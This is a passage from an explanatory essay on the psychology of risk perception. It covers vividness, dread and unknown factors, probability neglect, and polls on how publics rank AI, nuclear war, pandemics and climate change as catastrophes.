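Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal-level theory offers another reason why an abstract danger might seem unlikely. It concerns psychological distance, which is how remote something seems in time, place, social relationship or likelihood. According to the theory, people think of distant things in terms of their purpose and main features, and of near things in more detail. For example, they might think of next year's holiday as "a rest" and tomorrow's as packing, tickets and a taxi at six.

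The theory also says that events that seem distant in one way tend to seem distant in others, and that distance leads people to think abstractly and abstract thinking makes events seem more distant. Cheryl Wakslak and Trope reported in 2009 that people who had been thinking abstractly judged events to be less probable than people who had been thinking concretely. If so, the phrase "existential risk from advanced AI" would make the danger seem less likely both because it is abstract and because people may place the event in a distant future.

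But this theory offers weaker support than it once seemed to. In 2015 Courtney Soderberg and colleagues combined many experiments and found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, and concluded that researchers had substantially overestimated both the effect and the evidence for it. Sherman and colleagues' result doesn't depend on the theory, because it can be explained by how easily people imagined the symptoms.

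### How much difference does vividness make?

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and called the persuasive effect of vivid messages "weak if existent at all". If ease of picturing strongly affected judgment, vivid messages should be much more persuasive than dull ones. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, noted that vividness had sometimes helped persuasion, sometimes undermined it and sometimes done nothing. They argued that the outcome depends on how favorable people's available information is. On this view, a vivid account of a danger could fail to persuade people if it mainly made them think of objections.

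Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. The experiments compared vivid messages with duller ones, such as photographs with scientific diagrams or personal stories with statistics. On average, vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions to act by 0.39. With a shift of 0.31, the average person who saw the vivid message was more persuaded than about 62% of those who saw the dull one (no effect would give 50%). Without the outlying studies, the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

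Even these figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out studies that reported a nonsignificant result without giving the means, and such studies probably found little or no effect. The remaining studies were distributed unevenly, as they would be under publication bias. They concluded that this bias was unlikely, which seems too confident given that a statistical test for it fell just short of significance.

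Several details of the analysis bear on whether vividness could explain how people rank catastrophes:

- Vividness had a larger effect on attitudes when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as a disease.
- Experiments that compared abstract with concrete material found smaller effects on intentions than the others did. Testimonials from individuals had larger ones.
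- The effect was larger in studies where people remembered more of the message. This fits the availability account, but only eight studies of attitudes and four of intentions measured it.

None of this directly contradicts Sherman and colleagues, because the experiments in the meta-analysis measured attitudes and intentions, and a person can come to think a disease more likely without changing either. But the claim that a lack of images keeps a danger at the bottom of the public's list is also a claim about attitudes and priorities, where the average effect is small.

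*From Mentally Doing to Actually Doing* (Ceylan, Diehl and Wood, 2023) combined 237 results on the effects of imagining using a product or doing something else as a consumer, and likewise found a positive but small effect. *Beyond the Obvious*, by Pham, Meyvis and Zhou, casts doubt on the idea that vivid information works by creating pictures in the mind. If it did, people who habitually form vivid mental images should respond to it most strongly. In four studies they rarely did, and their imagery may even have weakened the effect.

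People nevertheless expect vividness to persuade. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, although the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more. This expectation may be part of why people on each side of the argument about AI so readily explain the other side's view by what that side can or cannot picture.

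### What the theory predicts for a danger nobody has seen

The experiments on imagining and unpacking predict that people will give too little weight to a danger described only as a category, such as "human extinction" or "loss of control of AI", because few causes come to mind and they may fail to picture it. The experiments also predict that people will give too much weight to the same danger when it is described as a detailed scenario with a plausible cause, whether the scenario comes from an analyst's report or a film. One person could make both errors in the same conversation by dismissing the category and then finding a particular story far too convincing.

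This makes it hard to predict whether availability will move AI up or down in a ranking. A survey that asks about "AI" alongside "a nuclear war between Russia and the United States" compares a broad category with something much closer to a scenario, and some of the difference in the answers may come from the wording. But given the evidence about vividness, wording or imagery alone is unlikely to explain a very large gap.

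## What makes a hazard dreaded, and where does AI fall?

Most people can easily picture a car crash, but they are more likely to object to a new reactor nearby than to a new road. The Oregon psychologists who took up Starr's question suspected that such differences come from what people believe about a hazard, such as whether they could control it or whether it might kill thousands at once.

### Nine scales and two factors

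In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues surveyed 76 people from the League of Women Voters about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food coloring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky as the lowest item. Others scored benefit in the same way. Everyone then said whether each item was safe enough and, if not, how many times safer it should be. Finally, they rated each item on nine seven-point scales, such as one running from "immediate" to "delayed" harm.

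Many of these scales overlap. For example, hazards that people face voluntarily also tend to strike them as familiar and controllable. Researchers use factor analysis to measure the overlap. A school might grade pupils in algebra, geometry, French and Spanish. If the pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry, and those who do well in French also do well in Spanish, then two numbers per pupil, one for mathematics and one for languages, can replace the four grades with little loss of information. In the risk studies, hazards correspond to pupils and scales to school subjects. A factor is one of the replacement numbers, and a scale's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor.

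In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the survey almost exactly with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The table gives the loadings from both surveys. A high score on each scale means more of the quality in the left column.

| Scale | Unknown factor, 1978 | Dread factor, 1978 | Unknown factor, 2013 | Dread factor, 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
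| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Squaring a scale's two loadings and adding them gives the share of the differences among hazards on that scale that the two factors capture. For the "dreaded" scale in 2013, that share was (−0.20)² + 0.90² = 0.85, or 85%. Across all nine scales, the two factors captured 84%, compared with 80% in 1978.

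The calculation produces only numbers, so researchers have to name the factors. Fischhoff and colleagues called theirs "technological risk" and "severity", and the loadings suggest why they didn't use the word "dread". Only fatality clearly belonged to what researchers now call the dread factor. The "dreaded" scale loaded on both factors, and lack of control loaded with newness and ignorance. In the 2013 survey, lack of control, catastrophe and dread all loaded on the same factor. Fox-Glassman and Weber caution that neither survey was large enough for a formal comparison, so some of the change may be noise. But the 2013 pattern resembles what Slovic's group found in the 1980s with other lists of hazards.

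The best known of those lists is in Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of risk*, which maps 81 hazards using ratings on more than a dozen scales. Its dread factor also includes an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. A hazard scores high on the unknown factor if its harm is unobservable, new, delayed and poorly understood by science and by the people exposed. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored at the high end of the dread factor. People also considered reactor accidents and radioactive waste poorly understood, and they rated genetic engineering especially high on the unknown factor.

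### Why nuclear power ranked so high

In *Rating the Risks*, which Slovic's group published in 1979, League members and students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items. A third lay group, members of a business and professional club, ranked it eighth, and experts considered it much less risky. The experts' ratings followed the estimated number of deaths per year so closely that they seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. The lay groups' ratings were only moderately related to annual deaths, but the researchers could predict the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly from dread, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and the participants' own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

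Asking about a disastrous year made the most difference to estimates for nuclear power. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over 25% expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year with 100 reactors running. The death estimate leaves out later cancers, which some respondents may have counted, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

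Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein point out in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that lay people can estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked to, but that they mean something broader by "risk" than experts do, including catastrophic potential and threats to future generations. This is arguably the better definition for ranking catastrophes, since a hazard that kills nobody in most years and millions in a bad one looks harmless if one counts only the deaths in a typical year. If the respondents made a mistake, it was in judging how bad or how likely the disaster would be.

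The same review reports that dread was the most important factor in what people wanted done about a hazard. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. The experts' views depended much less on either factor.

Perceptions of nuclear power have changed since then, mostly on the unknown factor. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, it had fallen to tenth of 30 items on that factor, where it had once stood out, but it still had the highest dread score. The overall order of perceived risks hardly changed between the two surveys, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

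The link between perceived risk and the desire for more safety changed more. In 1978 the two correlated at 0.66 to 0.75, depending on the group, but in 2013 the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet the average answer was that their current level of risk was acceptable. That average can hide disagreement. With the type of mean the researchers used, one person who wants handguns to be ten times safer and another who would accept ten times the risk average out to "no change". Still, high perceived risk evidently doesn't guarantee agreement that something should be done.

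### What the averages hide

Most of these results describe average ratings, which was the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg's main criticism of them. He argued that the usual factors explain only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' risk ratings, far less than the published figures suggest.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same data can support both claims. Suppose a population's average risk ratings differ across hazards with a variance of 1, all of it explained by dread, and individuals' ratings differ from each average with a variance of 4. Dread then explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in individual ratings. If the researchers average over 75 people, the individual differences mostly cancel out, leaving a variance of 4/75, or about 0.05. Dread then explains 1/1.05, or 95%, of the variance in the averaged ratings. A theory can therefore predict a population's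 average ratings well but an individual's ratings poorly.

For public rankings of catastrophes, we often want the averages. But Sjöberg also objected that people only rate the qualities researchers ask about. He found that judgments of whether a technology tampers with nature helped explain its perceived risk, but none of the original nine scales measured this. He also doubted that dread causes perceived risk, since people may dread something because they have already decided it is dangerous.

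Other methods give different maps, and Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded that there was "no universal cognitive map". In a study they describe, Eric Johnson and Tversky asked people directly how similar 18 hazards were to one another. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although it scored very differently from them on the usual scales. Johnson and Tversky speculated that much of the public argument about reactors came from the resemblance between nuclear power and nuclear war. If so, a technology can get its reputation from whatever people think it resembles, and the scales won't necessarily show where that reputation came from.

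The two factors also fit some diseases badly. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analyzed how Americans rated COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each on the nine standard measures. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality grouped together for all four, as did being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists. But for two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Control also moved between factors from 1978 to 2013, so it is the least settled part of the theory. This makes AI harder to place on the map, because the fear of losing control is central to arguments about AI catastrophe.

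### Words that come to mind about nuclear waste

Rating scales show that people dread nuclear technology, but not what they are thinking of when they do. When the US government planned to bury its most radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Slovic and his colleagues asked survey respondents for the first thoughts or images that an underground nuclear waste store brought to mind. The answers were overwhelmingly negative. Respondents often mentioned danger and death, along with pollution, leaks and war, and few mentioned jobs or any other benefit.

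In *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991) trace such images back to the discovery of radioactivity, decades before anyone built a bomb, and argue that nuclear weapons then linked the images to reality. Imagined and demonstrated dangers can combine in this way. Nuclear waste in a tunnel can't explode like a warhead, but it shares a name and a history with nuclear weapons.

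They give a second reason for the opposition that has little to do with imagery. The country's military weapons plants had mishandled their radioactive waste, which created distrust that officials could not quickly undo. A Nevada resident who thought "leak" on hearing about the repository may have been drawing on that record. Slovic (2010), in *The Psychology of Risk*, likewise stresses trust as an influence on perceived risk. Such distrust can be excessive, but it is a response to evidence about the people in charge. Calling the public's dread of nuclear waste a bias would first require showing that it exceeds what the record justifies.

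The direction of influence is also uncertain, because people who already opposed the repository for other reasons would probably have given unpleasant words when asked for associations.

### Feelings as a shortcut

The affect heuristic is one explanation of how such images could influence judgments of risk. If people judge by feeling, a bad feeling about something will make it seem both more dangerous and less useful.

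Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested this in 2000. In one experiment, students rated the risks and benefits of various hazards, some of them under time pressure. Those students were more likely than the others to give low benefit ratings to hazards they rated as high in risk, as one would expect if having less time to think made them rely more on feeling. In another experiment, the researchers gave students information about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Students who read only that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimates of the risks, and those who read that the risks were low tended to raise their estimates of the benefits.

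A shared feeling would produce this result, but so would a reasonable guess. A student who learns that a technology is extremely useful may infer that engineers and regulators have worked to make it safe. The effect of time pressure is harder to explain by this kind of inference.

Not everyone sees risk and benefit as opposites. In the 2013 survey, the average risk and benefit ratings of the 30 items were practically unrelated. People rated smoking as risky and nearly worthless, but surgery and motor vehicles as both risky and very beneficial. A 1983 study, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein summarize, grouped people by their answers. Some consistently saw high-benefit activities as low in risk. Others saw some activities as high in both and some as low in both, which suggests that they were thinking about trade-offs.

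Strong feelings may also make people less sensitive to probability. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical loss. For some the loss was $20, and for others it was a painful electric shock. The table shows the median answers.

| Loss | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | $1 | $18 |
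| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The probability was 99 times as high in the last column, but people would pay only 1.4 times as much to avoid a shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that people react to the thought of a shock and largely ignore how likely it is. However, Peter McGraw and colleagues later argued that the type of outcome might matter more than the emotion. Even a calm person would find it much harder to put a price on a 1% chance of an electric shock than to multiply $20 by 1%.

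In 2002, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the name "probability neglect" to people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to how likely it is. He asked law students how much they would pay to remove a small cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The size of the risk affected their answers less when he described the cancer in gruesome terms. Sunstein worried that this tendency would lead people to demand expensive public policies to protect against very unlikely dangers.

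The shock experiment suggests that the opposite error is also possible. People who offer $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and only $10 to avoid a near-certain one are offering a lot to avoid the small risk, or very little to avoid the large one. If people neglect probability in the same way when they think about catastrophes, they would treat a 0.1% chance of disaster and a 10% chance as about the same. They could then be too alarmed by the first or not alarmed enough by the second, so knowing that people neglect probability doesn't tell us whether they are overreacting.

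### Road deaths after September 11

Gigerenzer made the most famous attempt to estimate how many deaths dread causes outside the laboratory. In 2004 he suggested that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans had avoided flying and driven instead, although driving is more dangerous per mile. He compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that about 350 additional people had died on the roads, more than the number of passengers and crew on the four hijacked planes. In a later paper he extended the period to a year and raised the estimate to about 1,500.

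Gigerenzer uses "dread risk" to mean an unlikely event that kills many people at once. He didn't measure anyone's dread, and the argument needs several steps: people flew less because they were afraid, they made the same trips by car, and the extra driving caused the extra deaths. Other researchers have questioned these steps:

- Jenny Su and colleagues reported in 2009 that the rise in road deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, where drunk and drugged driving had also increased. They thought that stress had made people drive worse.
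- After the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, Alejandro López-Rousseau found that Spaniards took fewer trains for a while, but he found no increase in driving or in road deaths.
- Longer security lines made short flights less convenient after September 2001. Some travelers may have switched to cars to save time.

Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer answered part of this criticism in 2012 with figures for individual states. Driving had increased more in states close to New York and in those with better opportunities to drive, and deaths had increased more where driving had. The figures support the link between more driving and more deaths, but they don't show whether people drove out of fear or because flying was inconvenient. Some people probably died because they were afraid to fly, but the number is much less certain than frequent retellings of the story imply.

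### How people rate AI

Nuclear power, arsenic and hijacked planes have all harmed people or caused accidents. Researchers have begun to apply similar scales to AI, though mostly to its everyday uses.

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards. The AI hazard was generative AI, which they defined as software that produces text, images or video, such as ChatGPT. Participants rated each hazard's overall riskiness and then its qualities, on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged five of these ratings into a dread score and four into an unknown score.

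| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of passwords and logins | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

AI was easily the least understood of the seven hazards, even among the participants who rated their own expertise highest. But it ranked only fourth on dread, barely above the middle of the scale, and second to last on overall risk. Comparing it with identity theft is somewhat unfair, because identity theft is a harm by definition, while generative AI is a tool that most people use without incident. Browsing the internet, the only hazard rated less risky, is also an ordinary activity.

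The individual answers give a better idea of what makes AI seem risky. Participants who dreaded generative AI more also tended to consider it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47. That was the highest of the seven hazards, but dread still accounts for only 22% of the variation in perceived risk, close to Sjöberg's figure. How unknown participants found AI had effectively no correlation with how risky they considered it (−0.05).

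*Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society* (Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues, 2024) reports a preliminary study in which 291 people, mostly young Europeans, rated AI's value to society at 3.93 out of 5 and its risk at 3.01. They were probably thinking of the harms the questions mentioned, which were violations of privacy and effects on jobs, public health and education. People who saw more risk tended to see less value (a correlation of −0.31), as the affect heuristic predicts. In the main study, participants rated particular applications that many people already know, and they rated medical uses such as assisted surgery the riskiest. People understandably worry most about a machine that could injure them during an operation, so these ratings are far from a measure of how much they fear a global catastrophe.

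Philipp Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,100 Germans about a much wider range of harms, asking each to rate 15 of 71 brief scenarios about AI in the next ten years (Dolan, 2025, *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*). The scenarios included conversation for the elderly, criminal misuse, surveillance, AI in warfare and AI that makes life-and-death decisions. Perceived benefit was by far the strongest predictor of how positively people judged a scenario, and perceived risk was a weaker one.

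This result means that a difference in perceived usefulness changed the German participants' overall opinion more than an equal difference in perceived risk. A scenario could therefore seem risky and still win approval if people thought it useful enough. Only a minority of the scenarios won approval, and people often saw even those as risky. On average, participants rated the risks higher than the benefits and took a negative view overall.

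The German respondents were more negative than Gabbiadini and colleagues' participants, perhaps because they were older (their median age was 51, and older respondents saw more risk) or because their scenarios included war and surveillance. So the average attitude to AI depends a good deal on which uses of AI people are asked about.

Brauner and colleagues also found little or no relationship between how likely people thought a scenario was and how risky they thought it was. People may have neglected probability, or they may have taken the risk question to mean how risky the development would be if it happened, in which case there was no reason for the two answers to be related.

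### A dreaded and unfamiliar hazard

None of these surveys measured dread of human extinction or of AI systems that nobody can stop, so they don't show where people would place such a disaster on Slovic's map. It would closely match the dread factor, because it would be uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on people without their consent. It would also be new and poorly understood by science. If people rated it that way, it would fall near reactor accidents and radioactive waste, which were among the hazards people most wanted strictly regulated.

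So the psychometric theory predicts that people who take the danger of AI seriously will want strong controls even though no AI catastrophe has happened, not simply that AI will be neglected. When Brauner and colleagues asked what the main focus of AI governance should be, 45% of the German respondents chose human control and oversight, the most common answer. This fits the prediction, but it only shows which goal people preferred, not how strict they wanted the rules to be.

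A small accident could also greatly change how people see such a hazard. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody immediately, but it changed the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues proposed that an accident with a poorly understood technology worries people, even if it kills few, because it might be a sign of future trouble.

Being unfamiliar may not increase concern in the absence of an accident. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, people rated hazards as *less* risky if they scored higher on the unknown factor. Their results amount to a formula for the average perceived risk of a hazard:

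perceived risk = 35.3 − 4.48 × unknown + 4.36 × dread

where both factor scores are zero for an average hazard. A hazard one unit above average on both would get 35.3 − 4.48 + 4.36, or about 35.2. The two effects nearly cancel, and this dreaded but unfamiliar hazard would seem no riskier than average.

This formula may not apply to AI disasters. The least understood items on the 2013 list included food coloring, food preservatives and vaccinations, which few people expect to kill them. The loadings also show that hazards scoring high on the unknown factor tended to score low on fatality. People may have rated these items as low in risk because they seemed mild, not because they were unfamiliar. An AI system that could kill millions would be both new and deadly, and few such hazards remained on the list by 2013.

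The Italian results avoid this problem because they compare different people's opinions of the same technology. Unfamiliarity with generative AI was unrelated to its perceived risk, but dread was fairly strongly related to it. If people rank AI below other dangers, it may be because the AI they know, such as a chatbot that drafts their emails, doesn't frighten them much.

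## How do events and images move nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in the public ranking?

Most of the experiments on recall and imagination were short and dealt with fairly ordinary dangers. A war or an epidemic can make a catastrophe easier to think of across whole countries, so polls taken before and after such an event can test availability outside the laboratory. If availability strongly affects how people rank catastrophes, a hazard should rise in the ranking when an event brings it to mind and fall as the memory fades.

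### Nuclear war after the invasion of Ukraine

Since 2016, YouGov has repeatedly asked people in Britain which causes are most likely to lead to human extinction. They can choose up to three from a list that includes nuclear war, asteroids and the bees dying out. YouGov also asks whether the government should have contingency plans for each. It polled 1,747 adults on 21–23 January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, and asked again soon after the invasion.

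The table combines YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most likely cause* (2016) and *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence* (2023) with the two polls from 2022. The first figure is the share of respondents who named the cause, and the figure in brackets is the share who wanted contingency plans for it.

| Poll | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic |
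| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 38% (76%) | 31% (75%) | 27% (73%) |
| January 2022 | 43% (79%) | 42% (81%) | 30% (84%) |
| After the invasion | 61% (87%) | 41% | little changed |
| 2023 | 55% (88%) | 38% (82%) | 29% (87%) |

As availability predicts, nuclear war gained 18 points soon after the invasion, while YouGov found that every other cause stayed about the same. People had therefore not become gloomier about everything. Nuclear war had gained only five points in the more than five years before the invasion.

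But the risk of nuclear war had probably risen too. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads, it was fighting a country that NATO members were arming, and Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert within days of the invasion. Even people who had never pictured a mushroom cloud had good reason to move nuclear war up the list. The poll can't show how much of the change came from nuclear war being easier to imagine and how much from it seeming more likely.

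The effect of a shocking event should wear off as people get used to it, so we might learn more from what happened next. The share naming nuclear war fell slightly by 2023 but then rose again. Shawcroft, in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, puts it at two thirds in January 2025. She is an officer of London CND, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, but the figure comes from a YouGov poll of 2,225 adults (Field, 2025, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*).

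Fear of war kept growing after that. In a Politico poll in February 2026, 43% of Britons thought a world war could start within five years, according to Origo's *Sokkoló adatok* (2026), and at least a third thought nuclear weapons might be used in that time. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) puts the figure for a world war at 30% in March 2025. The shock of the invasion alone can't explain four years of concern. But the war has stayed in the news, so it has kept reminding people of the danger as well as being evidence of it.

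The British question only measures which causes of extinction people consider most likely, not how likely they think extinction is. In January 2022, 9% thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, and YouGov found no increase in 2023. The war changed which causes people named much more than how likely they thought extinction was.

A small change in someone's estimates can change their answer. Suppose a woman naming three causes puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% from a pandemic, 0.4% from climate change, 0.3% from an asteroid and 0.25% from nuclear war. She leaves out nuclear war because it comes fourth. If she raises it to 0.35%, it comes third and she names it, although her total for the four causes has risen only from 1.45% to 1.55%. So we can't tell from an 18-point jump how much more dangerous people thought nuclear war had become.

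### Why COVID-19 hardly changed the list

COVID-19 seems a stronger test because people in Britain lived through it. It was in the news every day for two years, and many people lost a relative or friend. Yet the share who named a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction rose only from 27% to 30%, which YouGov notes is within the margin of error. Support for pandemic contingency plans rose by much more, up 11 points to 84%, the highest for any hazard on the list.

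These answers are compatible if COVID-19 made pandemics seem both more frequent and survivable, since people now had a recent example of one that humanity survived. Kates's flood-plain managers treated the worst floods they remembered as a rough limit on future ones, and people may have treated COVID-19 the same way. The invasion of Ukraine reminded people of nuclear war, but they had no experience of surviving one, which might explain why the invasion had such a different effect.

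There is only weak evidence that people drew this lesson. YouGov asked people whether the response to the pandemic had changed their confidence that humanity would survive a threat of extinction. Slightly more said it had decreased (25%) than increased (19%), while 45% said it was unchanged. But the question was about how people and countries had responded, and someone could be disgusted by that response and still have learned that most people survive a coronavirus.

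The age groups in the tables from YouGov (2022) don't fit the explanation very well either. Among people aged 65 and over, 25% had become more confident of survival and 16% less. Among those aged 18 to 24, 14% had become more confident and 33% less. Yet 38% of the oldest group named a pandemic, compared with 18% of the youngest, when the oldest should have named it least if confidence in survival stopped people from doing so.

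Older people were already more worried about pandemics in 2016, but the gap seems to have grown. The youngest group was at 18% in both polls, while no older group was above 32% in 2016. COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people, which may be why they became more concerned. The youngest group in 2022 had only 162 people, though, so its figure could easily be off by several points.

The timing of the polls also makes the two events hard to compare. YouGov measured the effect of the invasion almost immediately, but the COVID-19 comparison uses a poll taken two years after the first outbreak. Many more people might have named a pandemic in April 2020 and changed their minds by 2022.

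### Concern about disease from Ebola to 2025

The polling organization Pew Research Center happened to survey 1,000 American adults by telephone from March 3 to 29, 2020, as COVID-19 was taking hold. Poushter and Fagan (2020) report in *Americans See Spread of Disease as Top International Threat* that 79% called the spread of infectious diseases a major threat to the United States, more than said so of terrorism or nuclear weapons. The figure was 52% during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014.

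Part of that increase happened within the month. Among people interviewed before President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, 73% called disease a major threat, compared with 84% of those interviewed from that day on. Fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19 by March 13, so hardly anyone in the first group could have known a victim. They must have relied on news and official warnings. In the studies of common causes of death, by contrast, deaths in people's own circles predicted their estimates better than media coverage did.

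People who became alarmed in early March 2020 because of news footage from Italian hospitals were right to worry, whatever the psychology behind their alarm. Covid-19 was spreading fast, and it went on to kill more than a million Americans.

*Americans' views of global threats differ by party, age* (Pew Research Center, 2025), a survey of 3,605 adults, found that the share who considered disease a major threat had fallen seven points since 2022. Pew lists disease after climate change, which 51% called a major threat, so concern about disease had probably returned to about its level during the Ebola outbreak. The comparison is rough because Pew asked in 2014 about the "rapid" spread of disease "from country to country", and it had since moved from telephone interviews to a panel of people who mostly answer online.

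Some of the fall was reasonable, because COVID-19 was much less dangerous by 2025. But that did not make a *new* pandemic less likely. If a serious pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, however long ago the last one ended. Pew's question covers both the current disease and future ones, so the fall could reflect accurate news about COVID-19, fading memories of it, or both.

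Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned about disease in March 2020, but by 2025 Democrats were 26 points more likely to call it a major threat. Ease of recall can't explain this gap, since both had lived through the same pandemic and could probably remember it about equally easily. They drew different conclusions from it, and some may have remembered the closed schools more than the disease.

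### The mushroom cloud

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so few people alive remember an attack, though most can picture one. In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian Spencer Weart traced how such images developed, from early fantasies about radioactivity to the bomb itself.

Witnesses to the early nuclear explosions compared the cloud to a cauliflower and other things as well as a mushroom. Weart thought the mushroom made the more powerful symbol because people already associated mushrooms with both life and death, as food and as poison. In 1946, a reporter at the American tests in the Pacific called the mushroom the common symbol of the atomic age.

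The mushroom cloud, the best-known image of nuclear war, shows the size of the explosion but not the victims, whom viewers have to imagine. A photographer has to be miles away to get the whole cloud in the frame. American occupation authorities also censored pictures of the injured in Japan, and most Americans saw few of them until 1952.

The image of the mushroom cloud has stayed much the same since then, but public concern has changed. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64% of Americans in 1959 considered nuclear war the country's most urgent problem. By 1964 only 16% did, and it soon disappeared from such polls. The news had changed in those five years, as the United States and the Soviet Union survived the Cuban missile crisis and signed a treaty in 1963 that banned nuclear tests above ground.

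The treaty was a fair reason to be less afraid. But it ended the mushroom clouds from American and Soviet tests while leaving the weapons in place, and the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986. Being able to picture nuclear war evidently doesn't keep it at the top of people's concerns when they see no reminders of it in the news.

### Two disaster films

Tversky and Kahneman remarked that a film can make nuclear war seem more likely. This idea got an unusually good test on November 20, 1983, when the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film that follows people in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear war and its aftermath. Around 100 million Americans watched it.

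*Before and After The Day After: The Unexpected Results of a Televised Drama* (1986), by William Adams and colleagues, compares telephone polls of Americans taken just before and just after the film was broadcast. Opinions on nuclear war and arms policy hardly changed. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak also studied the film's viewers and did find some effects, but these had more to do with how terrible people expected a nuclear war to be and whether they meant to oppose one.

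The film may have come too late to change much, because relations between the superpowers were already very bad and many Americans were already worried about nuclear war. Newspapers had also discussed the film for weeks, so it may already have partly influenced the people in the first poll. But if a film with such a large audience barely affected opinion, images alone probably can't move a hazard far up the public's list.

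*The Day After Tomorrow*, a Hollywood film released in May 2004, did something similar for climate change. In the film, global warming shuts down ocean circulation in the North Atlantic, causing extreme weather worldwide and then a new ice age. The geographer Anthony Leiserowitz expected the film to make climate change seem more likely and more severe, and abrupt rather than gradual. According to the grant summary on Grantome, he planned national surveys before, during and after the film's run.

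In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz (2004) surveyed just over 500 American adults a few weeks after the film's release. Of those who had seen it, 83% were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. About half of the viewers said the film had made them more worried.

That is a sizable difference, but only about one American adult in ten saw the film in a cinema. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised national concern by about one point, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. Leiserowitz found no general shift in public opinion. He also surveyed viewers too soon to know whether the effect lasted.

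People who pay to see a film about climate change may already have been more concerned about it. Leiserowitz adjusted for age, politics and other characteristics, but that can't fully remove this problem. Surveying filmgoers on their way in and out comes closer to removing it, because all of them have chosen to see the film.

In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) surveyed filmgoers in Britain and found that *The Day After Tomorrow* made them more concerned about climate change, at least in the short term. But it also made them think that extreme events caused by climate change were less likely. German cinema audiences also came out thinking climate change less probable, but they were more willing to act or to ask politicians to act.

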